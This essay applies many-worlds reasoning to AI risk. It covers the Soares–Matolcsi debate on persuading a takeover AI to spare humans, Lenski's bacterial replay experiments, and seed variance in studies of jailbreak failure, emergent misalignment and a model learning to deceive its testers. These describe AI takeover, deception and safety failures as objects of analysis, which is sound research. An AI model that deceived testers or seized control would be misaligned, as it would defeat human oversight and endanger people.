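Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it might not have changed much in the long run. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) covers the release that month of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so people may have missed only a few weeks of using GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision to shelve it would matter far more if the model would have caused an incident serious enough to change the law.

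### Soares's 75 coin flips

Soares, whose view is close to Ben's, defended his view in a 2024 exchange with Dávid Matolcsi, a LessWrong writer, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) had proposed that people in surviving branches could simulate civilizations like ours and reward any simulated AI that took over but left its humans alive. An AI that took over in a doomed branch might then spare the people there because it couldn't rule out being in one of the simulations.

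This works only if the surviving branches have enough weight to make the reward worthwhile. In a comment that Matolcsi quotes, Soares warned that a 20% chance of survival is not the same as survival in 20% of branches. He guessed that the result was "grossly overdetermined", meaning that so much already favors one result, whichever it is, that only a long series of accidents could change it. He later explained that it wouldn't be shocking if humanity were more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other outcome.

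Soares supposed that a doomed humanity was 75 quantum coincidences away from success, each with even odds, which gives the surviving branches a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 in 10²³. If the survivors control N stars and their branches have weight w, their entire wealth is worth w × N stars to an AI that values every extra star equally and considers all the branches together, by weight. The survivors can therefore buy a single star for people in the doomed branches only if w is at least 1/N. Soares's figure implies that N is around 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²².

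Matolcsi at first read 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chances in the last minute before someone switches on the AI. Soares replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that it was only the threshold for buying one star, and that he had not tried to estimate the surviving weight. He thought that if a population dies without coming anywhere near a solution, the branches in which the same people live probably have far less weight than 2⁻⁷⁵. His very rough rule was that the number of flips needed to save such a population is about the number of bits of information in the design of a safe AI that the population's researchers don't already know.

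This rule probably overestimates how many flips a rescue takes. An accident can give people more time or a better researcher, and they can then work out the design themselves instead of finding it by luck. The weights of different routes to survival also add up. If a million separate sets of 75 coincidences would each save humanity, and the sets barely overlap, the total surviving weight is about a million times 2⁻⁷⁵. That is about 2⁻⁵⁵, the same as if a rescue took only 55 flips.

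### Could so little depend on chance?

Matolcsi found it very surprising that the outcome could be so fixed over five years. He imagined a nuclear strike on Taiwan that halts chip development, while the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalizes the experiments, which work. Even a scenario that sounds this absurd could have a weight far above 2⁻⁷⁵. Suppose the strike has a weight of one in 10,000, the legal experiments one in 100,000, and a successful rescue by the resulting geniuses one in 10,000, each given the step before. The product is one in 10¹³, almost four billion times the 2⁻⁷⁵ threshold.

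Greenblatt made a narrower argument about Soares himself. He assumed that Soares was 35 and that the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by one in 10 billion if Soares had never existed. He treated Soares's conception, which depended on quantum randomness, as a single flip. One flip 35 years ago could therefore lower the risk by at least one in 10 billion, so 75 flips should be able to lower it by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

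A single flip is a generous assumption, since most of the siblings who might have been born instead would not have gone into AI safety. But even if only one possible conception in a billion would have produced someone equally useful, the surviving weight would be about 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁹, which is nearly 4,000 times the threshold.

Greenblatt also applied the argument to branches that split only ten years ago, when Soares already existed. Ten flips might change the weather, or who caught which infection, and so give Soares one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so its effect on the risk would be about one in 10 trillion. Multiplying that by the weight of ten flips (about one in a thousand) gives 10⁻¹⁶, which is still millions of times the threshold.

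Greenblatt noticed a weakness in his own argument. The figure of one in 10 billion is an average over some settled facts that would make Soares very helpful and others that would make him almost useless. We can't infer from it what happens in the branches if the unhelpful facts are true.

Dora, a fourth invented person, has a credence of 0.9 that settled facts doom humanity in all but 10⁻³⁰ of the weight, and 0.09 that they make survival practically certain. In both cases, one person's career changes almost nothing. She gives the remaining 0.01 to a balanced case, in which humanity survives in half of the branches and one career can change that share by one in 100 million. The average effect of a career is therefore 0.01 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is Greenblatt's figure. Yet Dora is 90% confident that 75 flips would not be enough to save humanity. Her cross-branch correlation, by the formula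 used for Ana, Ben and Carla, is about 0.97.

Greenblatt's argument therefore shows that Soares can't be certain the outcome is fixed to within 2⁻⁷⁵, but Soares didn't claim to be. He agreed that the surviving weight from the present is well above the threshold in some of the possibilities he considers plausible. He guessed that more than 75 flips would be necessary if Earth really is doomed, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

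Matolcsi is probably right about the threshold as long as dangerous AI is still some years away, because branches with wars or other large accidents have far more weight than 2⁻⁷⁵. But, as with the freak branches that Ben learned about, this makes almost no difference to what anyone should expect. Matolcsi said the point was "not a terribly important" one and that Soares could answer with one in a billion, which would still mean that outcomes are the same in all but a billionth of the weight.

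### Weeks, years and decades

Soares agreed that quantum events influence the outcome much more the earlier they happen. The table gives his answers from the 2024 discussion, which assume that Earth is heading for disaster.

| Branch point | What chance can still change | Would 75 flips be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The last moments, when people can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching | Almost nothing that matters | Very likely not |
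| The time of the discussion, in 2024 | Illnesses, elections, wars, the order of discoveries | Probably not, but he was unsure |
| Fifty years earlier | Also which people exist | Very likely |

Soares didn't know when the points of no return come. He thought they might come weeks, months or years before the end, but not decades, because over decades chance changes who makes up much of the population. Matolcsi objected that years and decades differ only in degree, since luck also affects how much useful work people do in a single year.

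"Very likely" in the last row means only that the surviving weight is probably above 2⁻⁷⁵. A weight of one in a trillion would easily meet that threshold.

An earlier branch point also leaves fewer facts settled. If alignment is hard mainly because of the kind of AI that companies chose to develop in the 2010s, its difficulty varies between branches that split in 2000. Outcomes would usually be less correlated across those branches than across branches that split today, but some correlation would remain if mathematical facts about learning also affect the outcome.

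Matolcsi asked why the bargain should depend on humanity's chances from the present rather than from 200 years ago. The earlier date may be reasonable for the bargain, which only needs a civilization enough like ours to make the same offer. But it is the wrong date for predicting what will happen to the people now alive. The survivors in branches that split 200 years ago would be different people, and their success would be evidence about our future only to the extent that both histories depend on the same facts.

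Soares also objected to relying on these distant survivors because they would find it hard to tell which civilizations had existed and died, and which were merely plausible. They would therefore spread the resources they offered over a vast number of civilizations that never existed. He later withdrew this objection while negotiating a bet with Matolcsi, who convinced him that survivors don't need to know exactly who died, as long as the AIs can't tell the survivors' simulations from reality. The survivors could even watch a real alien species until it was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that as their test case. Soares conceded only the point about what the simulators would need to know, and did not take back his claim that "failure looks like it'll correlate across branches".

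### Does a fixed outcome make effort pointless?

Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all if the outcome was so overdetermined. Soares asked in reply whether Matolcsi would give up in a fully deterministic universe if he didn't know whether it would survive. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Kment proposes a rule for evaluating choices that helps explain why Matolcsi shouldn't give up. To evaluate an option, a person considers possible worlds in which she takes it and every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect is the same as in the actual world. She then asks how probable a good outcome is in those worlds.

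Suppose a student in a deterministic universe will pass an exam if she studies and fail if she doesn't. The questions don't depend on her decision, so she can hold them fixed and compare the two choices. She should therefore study, even though her result was determined long ago. An AI researcher can likewise hold the difficulty of alignment fixed and ask what difference her work would make.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks determinism alone makes effort pointless, but it did not persuade Matolcsi. He answered that quantum events had determined whether Soares or a less gifted sibling was born. He argued that if all the quantum events of the past 50 years together change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's whole career can't change it by more than that, and Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria.

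Soares said that such a low limit was much more likely to hold over years than over decades, so Matolcsi made a similar argument about a single year. He put the chance that someone as important as Soares dies, becomes seriously ill or loses their career to a scandal at 0.1% a year or more, and smaller misfortunes are more common. A branch at the 90th percentile of luck should therefore contain at least a hundredth of a year (about four days) more useful work than the median branch. If the total surviving weight is below 2⁻⁷⁵, the survival rate among the luckiest tenth of branches can be at most ten times that, or roughly 2⁻⁷². Four more days of work can then add at most about 2⁻⁷² to the chance of survival, and a whole year about a hundred times as much, or 2⁻⁶⁵.

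Matolcsi's own limit for a year was slightly more generous, at 2⁻⁶². Even so, with about 8 billion people alive today, a year of work would save at most two billionths of a life on average. He accepted that the work could still be worthwhile if humanity's survival also made an astronomically large future possible, but thought that working on malaria would be better if the figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁷⁵.

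Neither of these arguments depends on determinism. Matolcsi compared branches in which Soares does the work with branches in which someone else was born or Soares fell ill. If humanity dies in nearly all branches of both kinds, the work makes almost no difference, just as studying would not help the student if she would fail either way.

Matolcsi is right that Dora's career is almost worthless if she is in the doomed case, and the same is true if survival is practically certain. But she doesn't know which case she is in, and she works for the sake of the balanced one. Soares said much the same when he agreed that his choices matter in the possibilities where survival is sensitive to them.

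Whether her reason is good enough depends on the size of her effect and whom she cares about. With an average effect of one in 10 billion, her career would save 0.8 of a life among the 8 billion people alive today. If she cares only about them, she could probably do more good by donating to malaria prevention. To prefer AI safety, she would have to care about future generations as well, or think her career could achieve more than Greenblatt assumed. He deliberately chose a low figure, and said it would be somewhat surprising if Soares's effect were much smaller.

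Another participant compared AI safety to voting, where many people together can decide a result that none of them could have changed alone. Suppose survival requires the work of at least 500 out of 1,000 researchers, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of dropping out. More than half of them would drop out in only about one branch in 10¹²⁰⁰. A war or an epidemic could remove many of them at once, so the real fraction would be much higher. Humanity would survive in almost every branch because the researchers are so reliable, so it would be a mistake for all of them to conclude that they could stop. Each researcher could still say, as each voter can, that the result would be the same without her.

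Matolcsi had anticipated a related defense, in which Soares justifies his work by its link to the choices of similar people in other worlds, where the outcome really is undecided. Matolcsi argued that if this link counts, our own willingness to pay for a rescue should also count as part of what makes the survivors pay for ours. Soares had dismissed that idea, comparing it to a child taking credit for a firefighter's rescue because he would have done the same if he were big and strong. Matolcsi's complaint is fair if Soares relies on people in other worlds. Dora doesn't rely on them, because for all she knows, the outcome is undecided in her own world.

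## What would replaying history from today tell us?

When Greenblatt asked how much greater the risk would be if Soares had never existed, he was imagining a replay of history with different luck. Biologists have argued about such replays since 1989, when the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould published *Wonderful Life*. The book is about the Burgess Shale fossils from Canada, which are roughly 500 million years old, many from animal groups that later died out. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to that time and letting it run again. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again" (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*).

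In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty found two claims in Gould's book. The first is that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point, and the second is that the outcome depends on the starting point. He explains the second by contrast with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim and carries no trace of where it began. Whales, however, still have small pelvises because their ancestors had four legs.

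Either claim can be true without the other. A roulette wheel is unpredictable, but today's number doesn't depend on yesterday's. A calculator's answer depends entirely on the input, but the same input always gives the same answer. Ben, who thinks humanity survives in all branches or none, sees the future of AI as something like the calculator. In his view, a replay from today would end the same way every time, although a world where alignment was easier might have ended differently.

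Gould wasn't clear about which replay he meant. In some passages the tape restarts from an identical point, and in others someone first makes a tiny change. Blount and colleagues think he leaned toward the tiny change. In a later essay, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty disagrees, because Gould described his key experiment as one that begins "with the Burgess fauna intact" and lets a new round of extinctions determine which animals survive. Beatty adds that changing the start by hand leaves the source of the difference unexplained, whereas chance events after an identical start would explain it. Beatty's reading fits that passage better. But even his "identical" start only requires animals and environments that are indistinguishable, and two animals can be indistinguishable to a biologist while trillions of their molecules are in different places.

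### What stays the same in each replay?

Someone who says "if we ran this 100 times, it would go badly in 15" has to specify what the 100 runs have in common, because the number of bad outcomes can depend on it.

Suppose a company will start training an AI model tomorrow, and a forecaster wonders whether the model will learn to deceive its testers. This depends on three things. The first is whether the training method can produce a deceptive model, which is a mathematical fact. The second is whether the data, which the company has already collected, includes documents that encourage deception. The third is small physical accidents during training, which make the model deceptive in 75% of branches by weight if the method can produce a deceptive model and the documents are in the data. If either condition fails, the model is never deceptive.

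The method can in fact produce deception, and the documents are in the data, but nobody knows either fact. The forecaster knows that companies that collect data this way pick up such documents 40% of the time, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the method can produce deception.

| What stays the same | What varies | Deceptive models in 100 replays |
|---|---|---|
| The exact physical state, in a single world with deterministic laws | Nothing | 0 or 100 |
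| The quantum state | Accidents during training | About 75 |
| The large-scale facts, including the method and how the company collects data | Also which documents are in the data | About 0.4 × 75 = 30 |
| Only what the forecaster knows | Also whether the method can produce deception | About 0.5 × 30 = 15 |

All four answers are right about the same model on the same evening. If the forecaster learns that the method can produce deception, her credence rises from 15% to 30%. If she then finds the documents in the data, it rises to 75%. She could refine her estimate further only if deeper facts determined the accidents in advance.

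Whether there are such facts depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In some hidden-variable theories, particles have exact positions that determine every result, so an exact replay gives 0 or 100. Many-worlds also has deterministic laws, but its exact physical state is the quantum state. Every replay would therefore produce the same branches, and the branches with a deceptive model would have 75% of the weight each time.

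If we replay history with only the large-scale facts fixed, we need a rule for how often each unseen detail occurs. Physicists have such a rule for the molecules in a gas, but nobody has one for AI companies. The 40% in the example comes from comparing this company with others that collect data in the same way. Comparing it with all companies of the same size might give 10% or 60%.

If we hold fixed only what the forecaster knows, imagining replays is just a vivid way to state her credence. The imagined histories can differ on mathematical facts she doesn't know, which no real rerun could change. People who talk about running AI history 100 times usually mean this exercise, since they vary the difficulty of alignment along with everything else.

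### Twelve populations of bacteria

The biologist Richard Lenski had already begun a small version of Gould's experiment in 1988, although Gould thought nobody could ever carry it out. Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from essentially the same strain and grew them in identical flasks with little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each, which they can later thaw to restart the population from that point. The populations share large-scale conditions, but their molecules are not all in the same positions, so different mutations occur in each.

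By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations. All twelve had evolved larger cells and faster growth, often through mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. Six had evolved much higher mutation rates.

The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't consume when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one population began to consume it, and their numbers rose several-fold. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after 30 years this was still the only one of the twelve populations to have done so. One success in twelve is weak evidence about the underlying chance, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%.

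In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations. Either a single, extremely rare mutation was enough and could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or earlier mutations in this population had made the ability easier to evolve. They restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Bacteria that could consume citrate evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) reports that the researchers found no such mutants among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 early samples.

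This is good evidence that earlier mutations mattered. It also means that the chance of evolving the ability changed during the experiment. It was extremely low at the start and higher by generation 20,000. The share of branches in which humanity survives similarly depends on the branch point.

Replays also corrected a reasonable guess about an extinction. Bacteria that couldn't consume citrate shared a flask with the citrate consumers for more than 10,000 generations, then disappeared between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) suspected that the citrate consumers had evolved to compete better and had driven the other bacteria out. If so, the better competitors should already have been common in the last sample before the extinction, because useful mutations take hundreds of generations to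 spread. Most or all replays from that sample should then have ended in extinction too.

The researchers ran 20 replays of 500 generations from that sample and 20 more from generation 40,000, and the bacteria that had died out in the original experiment survived in all 40. They could also re-establish themselves among citrate consumers from generation 50,000, though in smaller numbers. Bad luck in the daily transfers couldn't explain the extinction. The flask held more than 10 million of these bacteria, and each had a 1% chance of being moved, so the chance of moving none was below 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. Turner and colleagues concluded that something had gone wrong in the laboratory, such as soap left in a flask.

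Twenty replays can't exclude moderate risks. If the chance of extinction had been 14% per replay, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all 20 survived. The replays also reproduced the conditions that the researchers intended, so they couldn't show how often accidents happen, such as someone leaving soap in a flask. A simulation of AI development that leaves out wars and laboratory accidents has the same weakness.

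Other experiments start from different points and give bacteria the same new task. In one that Blount and colleagues describe, researchers took a strain from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations, made three copies of each, and fed them a different sugar, maltose. Some strains were much better at using maltose than others at first, but after 1,000 generations they were nearly equal. In the 51 studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, overall fitness tended to repeat more reliably than the genetic changes behind it.

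"Humanity survives" is also a broad outcome, so it might recur even if the names, dates and companies were different. But the bacteria are weak evidence for this. Natural selection pushed all of them toward faster growth, and Blount and colleagues see no clear equivalent of that pressure in human history.

### Training the same model twice

AI developers can rerun a small part of history by repeating a model's training. A starting number called a seed determines the software's random choices, such as the network's initial numbers and the order of the training examples. A different seed gives a different model, even if everything else stays the same.

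Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small language models. They started with 75 models, three trained from different seeds on each of 25 collections of training data. They then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in two different orders. They measured how often each version failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful requests disguised to get past safety training.

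If two models failed equally often on every prompt, their results would have a correlation of 1. Models that shared their main training run and differed only in the order of the safety examples had an average correlation of 0.984. Changing the seed for the main run lowered the average to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779. So which prompts a model fails on depends more on randomness in its main training run than on its training data. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

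Chang and colleagues also trained one of the models twice more from its original seed, using the same data and the same type of chip both times. These two reruns had a correlation of only 0.851. Chips that do many calculations at once can add up numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, and training amplifies these tiny differences much as chaos does in the weather. Even with the same seed, then, two branches that split before a training run could end up with noticeably different models. (Developers can make their software do the arithmetic in a fixed order, usually at some cost in speed.)

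In other experiments the seed affected how harmful a model became. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave models further training on harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each set-up. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, although some of that gap came from randomness in its answers. But the further training made the models substantially more harmful in every set-up, so the direction of the effect was much more repeatable than its size.

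In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied an effect in which a model trained to write insecure computer code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Two models showed the effect with both seeds and three with only one. The seed may have mattered less than these counts suggest, because some of those three models may have been close to the threshold for statistical significance. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B became worse by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second change was significant, though a change of 1.02 points in another model was also significant.

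A technical fault can also look like a point where history could have gone another way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents trained on games that reward cooperation. In one game, the agents in most runs learned to earn more, but in two runs they ended up with the rewards of players who always betray each other. A numerical mismatch had developed in those two runs and spoiled the training, so they are poor evidence that AI agents could just as easily have turned out selfish.

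None of these figures measures how much AI outcomes vary between branches. Changing the seed keeps the company, the method and the laws the same, but over several years all three can differ between branches. And if the method has a flaw that affects every run, the results may be very similar and all dangerous.

People also react to the models they get. Suppose one training run in five produces a dangerous model, and a company's tests catch 90% of dangerous models and pass all safe ones. If the company retrains until a model passes, the chance that it releases a dangerous one is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. If 20 companies do this independently, at least one releases a dangerous model in about 39% of histories. Training runs vary just as much in both cases, but the risk to the world is very different. The risk would change again if the companies shared their tests, because a dangerous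 model that passed at one company would probably pass at the others.

### Replaying human history

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considered a much larger replay of history and argued that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, even with economic progress. Slavery was still profitable when Britain abolished it in most of its empire in 1833, and the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. The campaign owed a great deal to a small number of activists, many of them Quakers. He thought that if they had failed, slavery might have lasted much longer, perhaps to the present.

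This replay keeps the large-scale facts of the eighteenth century, such as its trade and technology, and varies who argued for what. The evidence makes it plausible that abolition could have come much later, but nobody can say whether it would have failed in 5% of replays or 50%. Other countries' decisions to abolish slavery don't help much with this estimate, because British pressure and example influenced many of them. Biologists have better evidence from a group of Caribbean lizards that Beatty discusses, which live on four large islands. No species in the group lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged type that lives on twigs and a longer-legged type that lives on trunks and the ground. Biologists can therefore compare four partly independent cases. For advanced AI, we can observe only one civilization, and its laboratories copy one another.

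Kahneman's remark about Hitler, Stalin and Mao involves a simpler replay. His one in eight chance that all three would be boys understates how much would change, since even a boy would probably have been genetically a brother of the man we know. But the century could still have been violent in the other seven eighths of replays. Germany might have found another violent nationalist leader after the First World War, and historians disagree about how likely that was.

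The result also depends on when the replay begins. In a replay from 1870, any of the three men might never be born, but by 1900 all three are alive, and only an early death or a different career can remove them. A replay of AI history from today is like the one from 1900. If the outcome is decided within ten years, nearly all the people who matter are already working on AI, investing in it or governing it.

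## Is it worth making sure that at least one branch survives?

Ben thinks humanity survives in all branches or in none, so he might want to spread the risk. If the outcome depends on a choice still to be made, he could try to get people to choose one way in some branches and the other way in the rest. Anyone with an iPhone can do this on a small scale. An app called Universe Splitter sends a signal to a laboratory in Switzerland, where a photon hits a partly silvered mirror. On the many-worlds interpretation, the photon both passes through and bounces off, so the phone shows one option in branches with half the total weight and the other option in the rest. The physicist Sean Carroll points out in *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an excerpt from his 2019 book published on Lit Hub, that anyone who leaves a hard decision to the app ensures that at least one branch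 gets the better choice.

### Quantum coins and ordinary coins

Suppose a hospital will save 30 patients if an electron's spin is measured as "up", which has weight 2/3, and none if it is measured as "down". If there is only one world, the expected number of lives saved is 2/3 × 30 = 20. If many-worlds is true, 30 patients live in branches with a total weight of 2/3, and someone who values each branch in proportion to its weight also gets 20. Carroll uses a spin with the same weights in the Future of Life Institute's *Sean Carroll on Consciousness, Physicalism, and the History of Intellectual Progress*, and argues that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, should do the same calculation whether or not many-worlds is true.

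Wallace gave Wiblin and Harris (2021) a similar answer in *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*. He added that if many-worlds is true, it always has been, so people who thought they were weighing probabilities were really weighing shares of branches. But his theorem leaves people free to decide how bad each outcome is. A man who once drove home drunk without an accident might judge himself more harshly after learning that the same drive killed someone in other branches. Wallace said many-worlds hadn't changed his own values this way, and that anyone who thinks clearly about small risks of disaster should already be worried about them.

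If Ben values outcomes in proportion to weight, he therefore has no reason to prefer a quantum coin to an ordinary one.

### The proposal to split the timeline

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed making decisions with quantum coins to "split the timeline" and protect against extinction. Choosing the color of a house this way would achieve nothing, because the same AI or asteroid would kill everyone whatever the color. The choice has to matter enough that humanity's fate under one option is at least partly independent of its fate under the other.

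If two options each have an independent 50% chance of saving humanity, trying both in different branches raises the chance that some branch survives from 50% to 1 − 0.5² = 75%. The average share of the weight that survives is still 50%. With ten independent options that each have a 20% chance, the chance that some branch survives would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, while the average share would stay at 20%.

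The writer suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, could have used a quantum coin flip to decide whether to invest in OpenAI. A broader plan was to feed quantum random numbers to websites and cryptocurrency contracts and hope that enough small differences would add up. This would take perhaps less than $10 million in initial funding. The organizers of ESPR, a summer program for students, had apparently already used quantum randomness to decide whether to admit some applicants.

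One participant in the discussion offered a different reason for taking chances. If humanity needs 500 units of progress on AI safety to survive, a 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guarantee of 409. This is a good argument for gambling when the outlook is poor, but it doesn't depend on there being many branches. The gamble raises the average chance of survival from 0 to 1% whether a quantum event or an ordinary coin decides the outcome.

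### A policy that might save or doom humanity

Another commenter imagined a decision about whether to speed up AI research in the United States. One policy has a 98% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other makes humanity safe, but nobody knows which is which, so each has a 50% chance of being the dangerous one.

The comparison needs an "ordinary" coin that lands the same way in every branch. A real toss may be partly quantum, so suppose the government instead looks up whether some distant digit of pi is odd or even. Every branch then gets the same policy, whereas a quantum coin would give each policy half of the weight.

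The results also depend on what the 98% means. If it is a weight, the dangerous policy leaves survivors in 2% of the branches that adopt it, by weight. An ordinary coin then gives a surviving weight of either 1 or 0.02, with equal credence, and a quantum coin gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51 for certain. If the 98% is a credence about a settled fact, the dangerous policy either kills everyone in every branch that adopts it or kills nobody. An ordinary coin then gives survival in every branch with a credence of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51, and otherwise death in every branch. A quantum coin gives survival in every branch with a credence of 0.02, and survival in branches with half the total weight with a credence of 0.98.

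| Meaning of the 98% | Coin | Average risk | Chance that at least 40% of the weight survives | Chance that at least 40% of the weight is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Ordinary | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | Quantum | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Credence | Ordinary | 49% | 51% | 49% |
| Credence | Quantum | 49% | 100% | 98% |

The commenter said the quantum coin raises the chance of saving at least 40% from 50% to 100%, and the chance of losing at least 40% from 48% to 99%. The first pair of figures is right if the 98% is a weight, but the second pair doesn't fit either meaning of the 98%.

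The 40% threshold also makes the quantum coin look better than a higher threshold would. If someone wanted at least 60% of the weight to survive, splitting would cut the chance of success from 50% to zero, or from 51% to 2% if the 98% is a credence. The coin replaces a gamble between very good and very bad totals with a mixture close to half and half. The risk to each person is 49% in every row, so whether this is an improvement depends on what one wants from the total.

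### When have branches already split enough?

A third commenter described a case in which splitting really would create a surviving branch. Take two fixed numbers, A and B, each a million binary digits long. Humanity commits to destroying itself if A is the product of exactly two primes. Nobody knows whether it is, but the answer is the same in every branch. (A random number of that length has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being such a product, so suppose that someone has chosen A and B to make the chance 50% for each, independently.)

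If everything depends on A, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving everywhere and a 50% chance of surviving nowhere. If a quantum coin toss instead determines whether A or B matters, there is a 25% chance that both numbers are safe, a 25% chance that neither is, and a 50% chance that humanity survives in exactly half of the weight. The chance of having any survivors rises to 75%, which is the benefit claimed for the proposal.

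This works only under the commenter's assumption that nothing else differs between branches, which the commenter noted is hard to imagine in reality. In some branches the doomsday machine would break, or the person in charge of it would refuse to press the button. If a committee had yet to choose A, and its choice depended on who came to the meeting, different branches would test different numbers even without a quantum coin.

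Likewise, survivors of AI almost certainly exist in some branch already, if very light branches count. When a large decision is so evenly balanced that someone would consider using a quantum coin, people will probably decide it differently in different branches anyway. One participant objected that fewer quantum events can affect a decision as it gets nearer. This objection is fair for a choice that someone will make tomorrow, but weaker for one several years away, which elections, illnesses and accidents could all influence.

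The commenter with the policy example thought it astronomically unlikely that a deliberate split would determine whether anyone survives in any branch, because there are so many branches. The commenter also argued that splitting the world once changes the outcome by at most a factor of two, which is tiny compared with anyone's uncertainty about how many branches survive. The factor-of-two limit doesn't hold for the weight of surviving branches. Suppose the dangerous policy leaves survivors with a weight of 10⁻³⁰ and the safe one saves everyone. If people would otherwise have adopted the dangerous policy nearly everywhere, choosing between the two with a quantum coin raises the surviving weight from almost nothing to a half.

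The proposer later added a note saying that the idea no longer seemed as exciting, citing the number of branches that already exist and another commenter's point that quantum events during the formation of eggs and sperm already change which people exist. A quantum coin could still give survivors a much larger share of the weight in the bad case, but a smaller share in the good case. It isn't needed to make sure that some people survive in at least one branch.

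### Should people in light branches count for less?

Carroll argues that branches should be weighted. If every branch counted fully, a utilitarian who thinks the universe contains more good than bad should want as many copies of it as possible. Carroll imagines a machine that measures one electron after another, doubling the total well-being each time. By that count, whoever switched it on would be the most moral person ever to live, although nobody's life would be any different. He concludes that a sensible utilitarian should multiply the well-being in each branch by the branch's "thickness", or weight. Physicists already do this with energy, which would otherwise double whenever a branch split in two.

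The comparison with energy can't prove that weighting is right, though it makes weighting look natural. No experiment could show that we are wrong about how much a person's life matters, in the way that one could show that energy isn't conserved. Carroll, who is not a utilitarian, relies mainly on the intuition that measuring electrons in a basement does nobody any good.

*Ethics in Many Worlds* takes the opposite view, that branching multiplies good and harm, so the stakes rise over time and large sacrifices now may be justified by later benefits. On this view, even if the number of branches doubled only once an hour, a minute of pain this time tomorrow would count as much as 2²⁴ minutes of pain now, or about 32 years.

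Wiblin asked Wallace whether it is worse to do harm early, before the branches multiply. Wallace answered with the example of kicking a kitten. If he kicks it now, a million later branches will each have one kick in their past. If he waits, a million versions of him will each kick a kitten. Either way, each branch ends up with one kick. This argument works for lasting injuries, but a pain that ends before the branches split is felt only once, so someone who counts branches could still prefer to have it happen early. Wiblin and Harris also include Wallace's better answer, that there is no definite number of branches to multiply by.

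A LessWrong reader raised a more serious objection to weighting. Someone betting on her own future can use weight as she would use probability, but ethics also concerns what life is like for other people. If there is only one world, a 1% chance of a world full of torture will probably never hurt anybody, but if many-worlds is true, a branch of weight 0.01 that is full of torture certainly hurts the people in it. If they feel their pain as fully as anyone else would, it seems wrong to count it for less, just as it would be wrong to care less about people because they live far away. Price likewise insists that pain in a low-weight branch is still "real pain".

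One reply is that a lighter branch contains less pain, although the pain is just as real. Greaves suggested saying of our successors in such a branch that "there is less of them", rather than that they are less real. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) gives a formula based on a similar idea, in which each person's quality of life counts in proportion to the amount of consciousness they have in that branch. If weight measures the amount of consciousness, it works like a head count, and a branch of weight 0.01 contains a hundredth as much suffering as the whole. Price can't see why concern for someone should depend on how much of them exists. Physics doesn't settle this, because the Schrödinger equation doesn't specify how much consciousness a branch contains.

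A more practical reason to use weight is that it lets us explain why reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile. Price describes a view on which every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on us, whatever its weight, and he argues that the lack of a definite number of branches doesn't make this view incoherent. Suppose one policy leads to survival in 99% of the weight and another in 1%. Humanity survives in some branches and dies in others under either policy, so someone with this view would have no reason to prefer the first. Weight is the only good way so far to explain why the first policy is better. This doesn't refute the LessWrong reader's objection, but anyone who accepts it would need to find another explanation.

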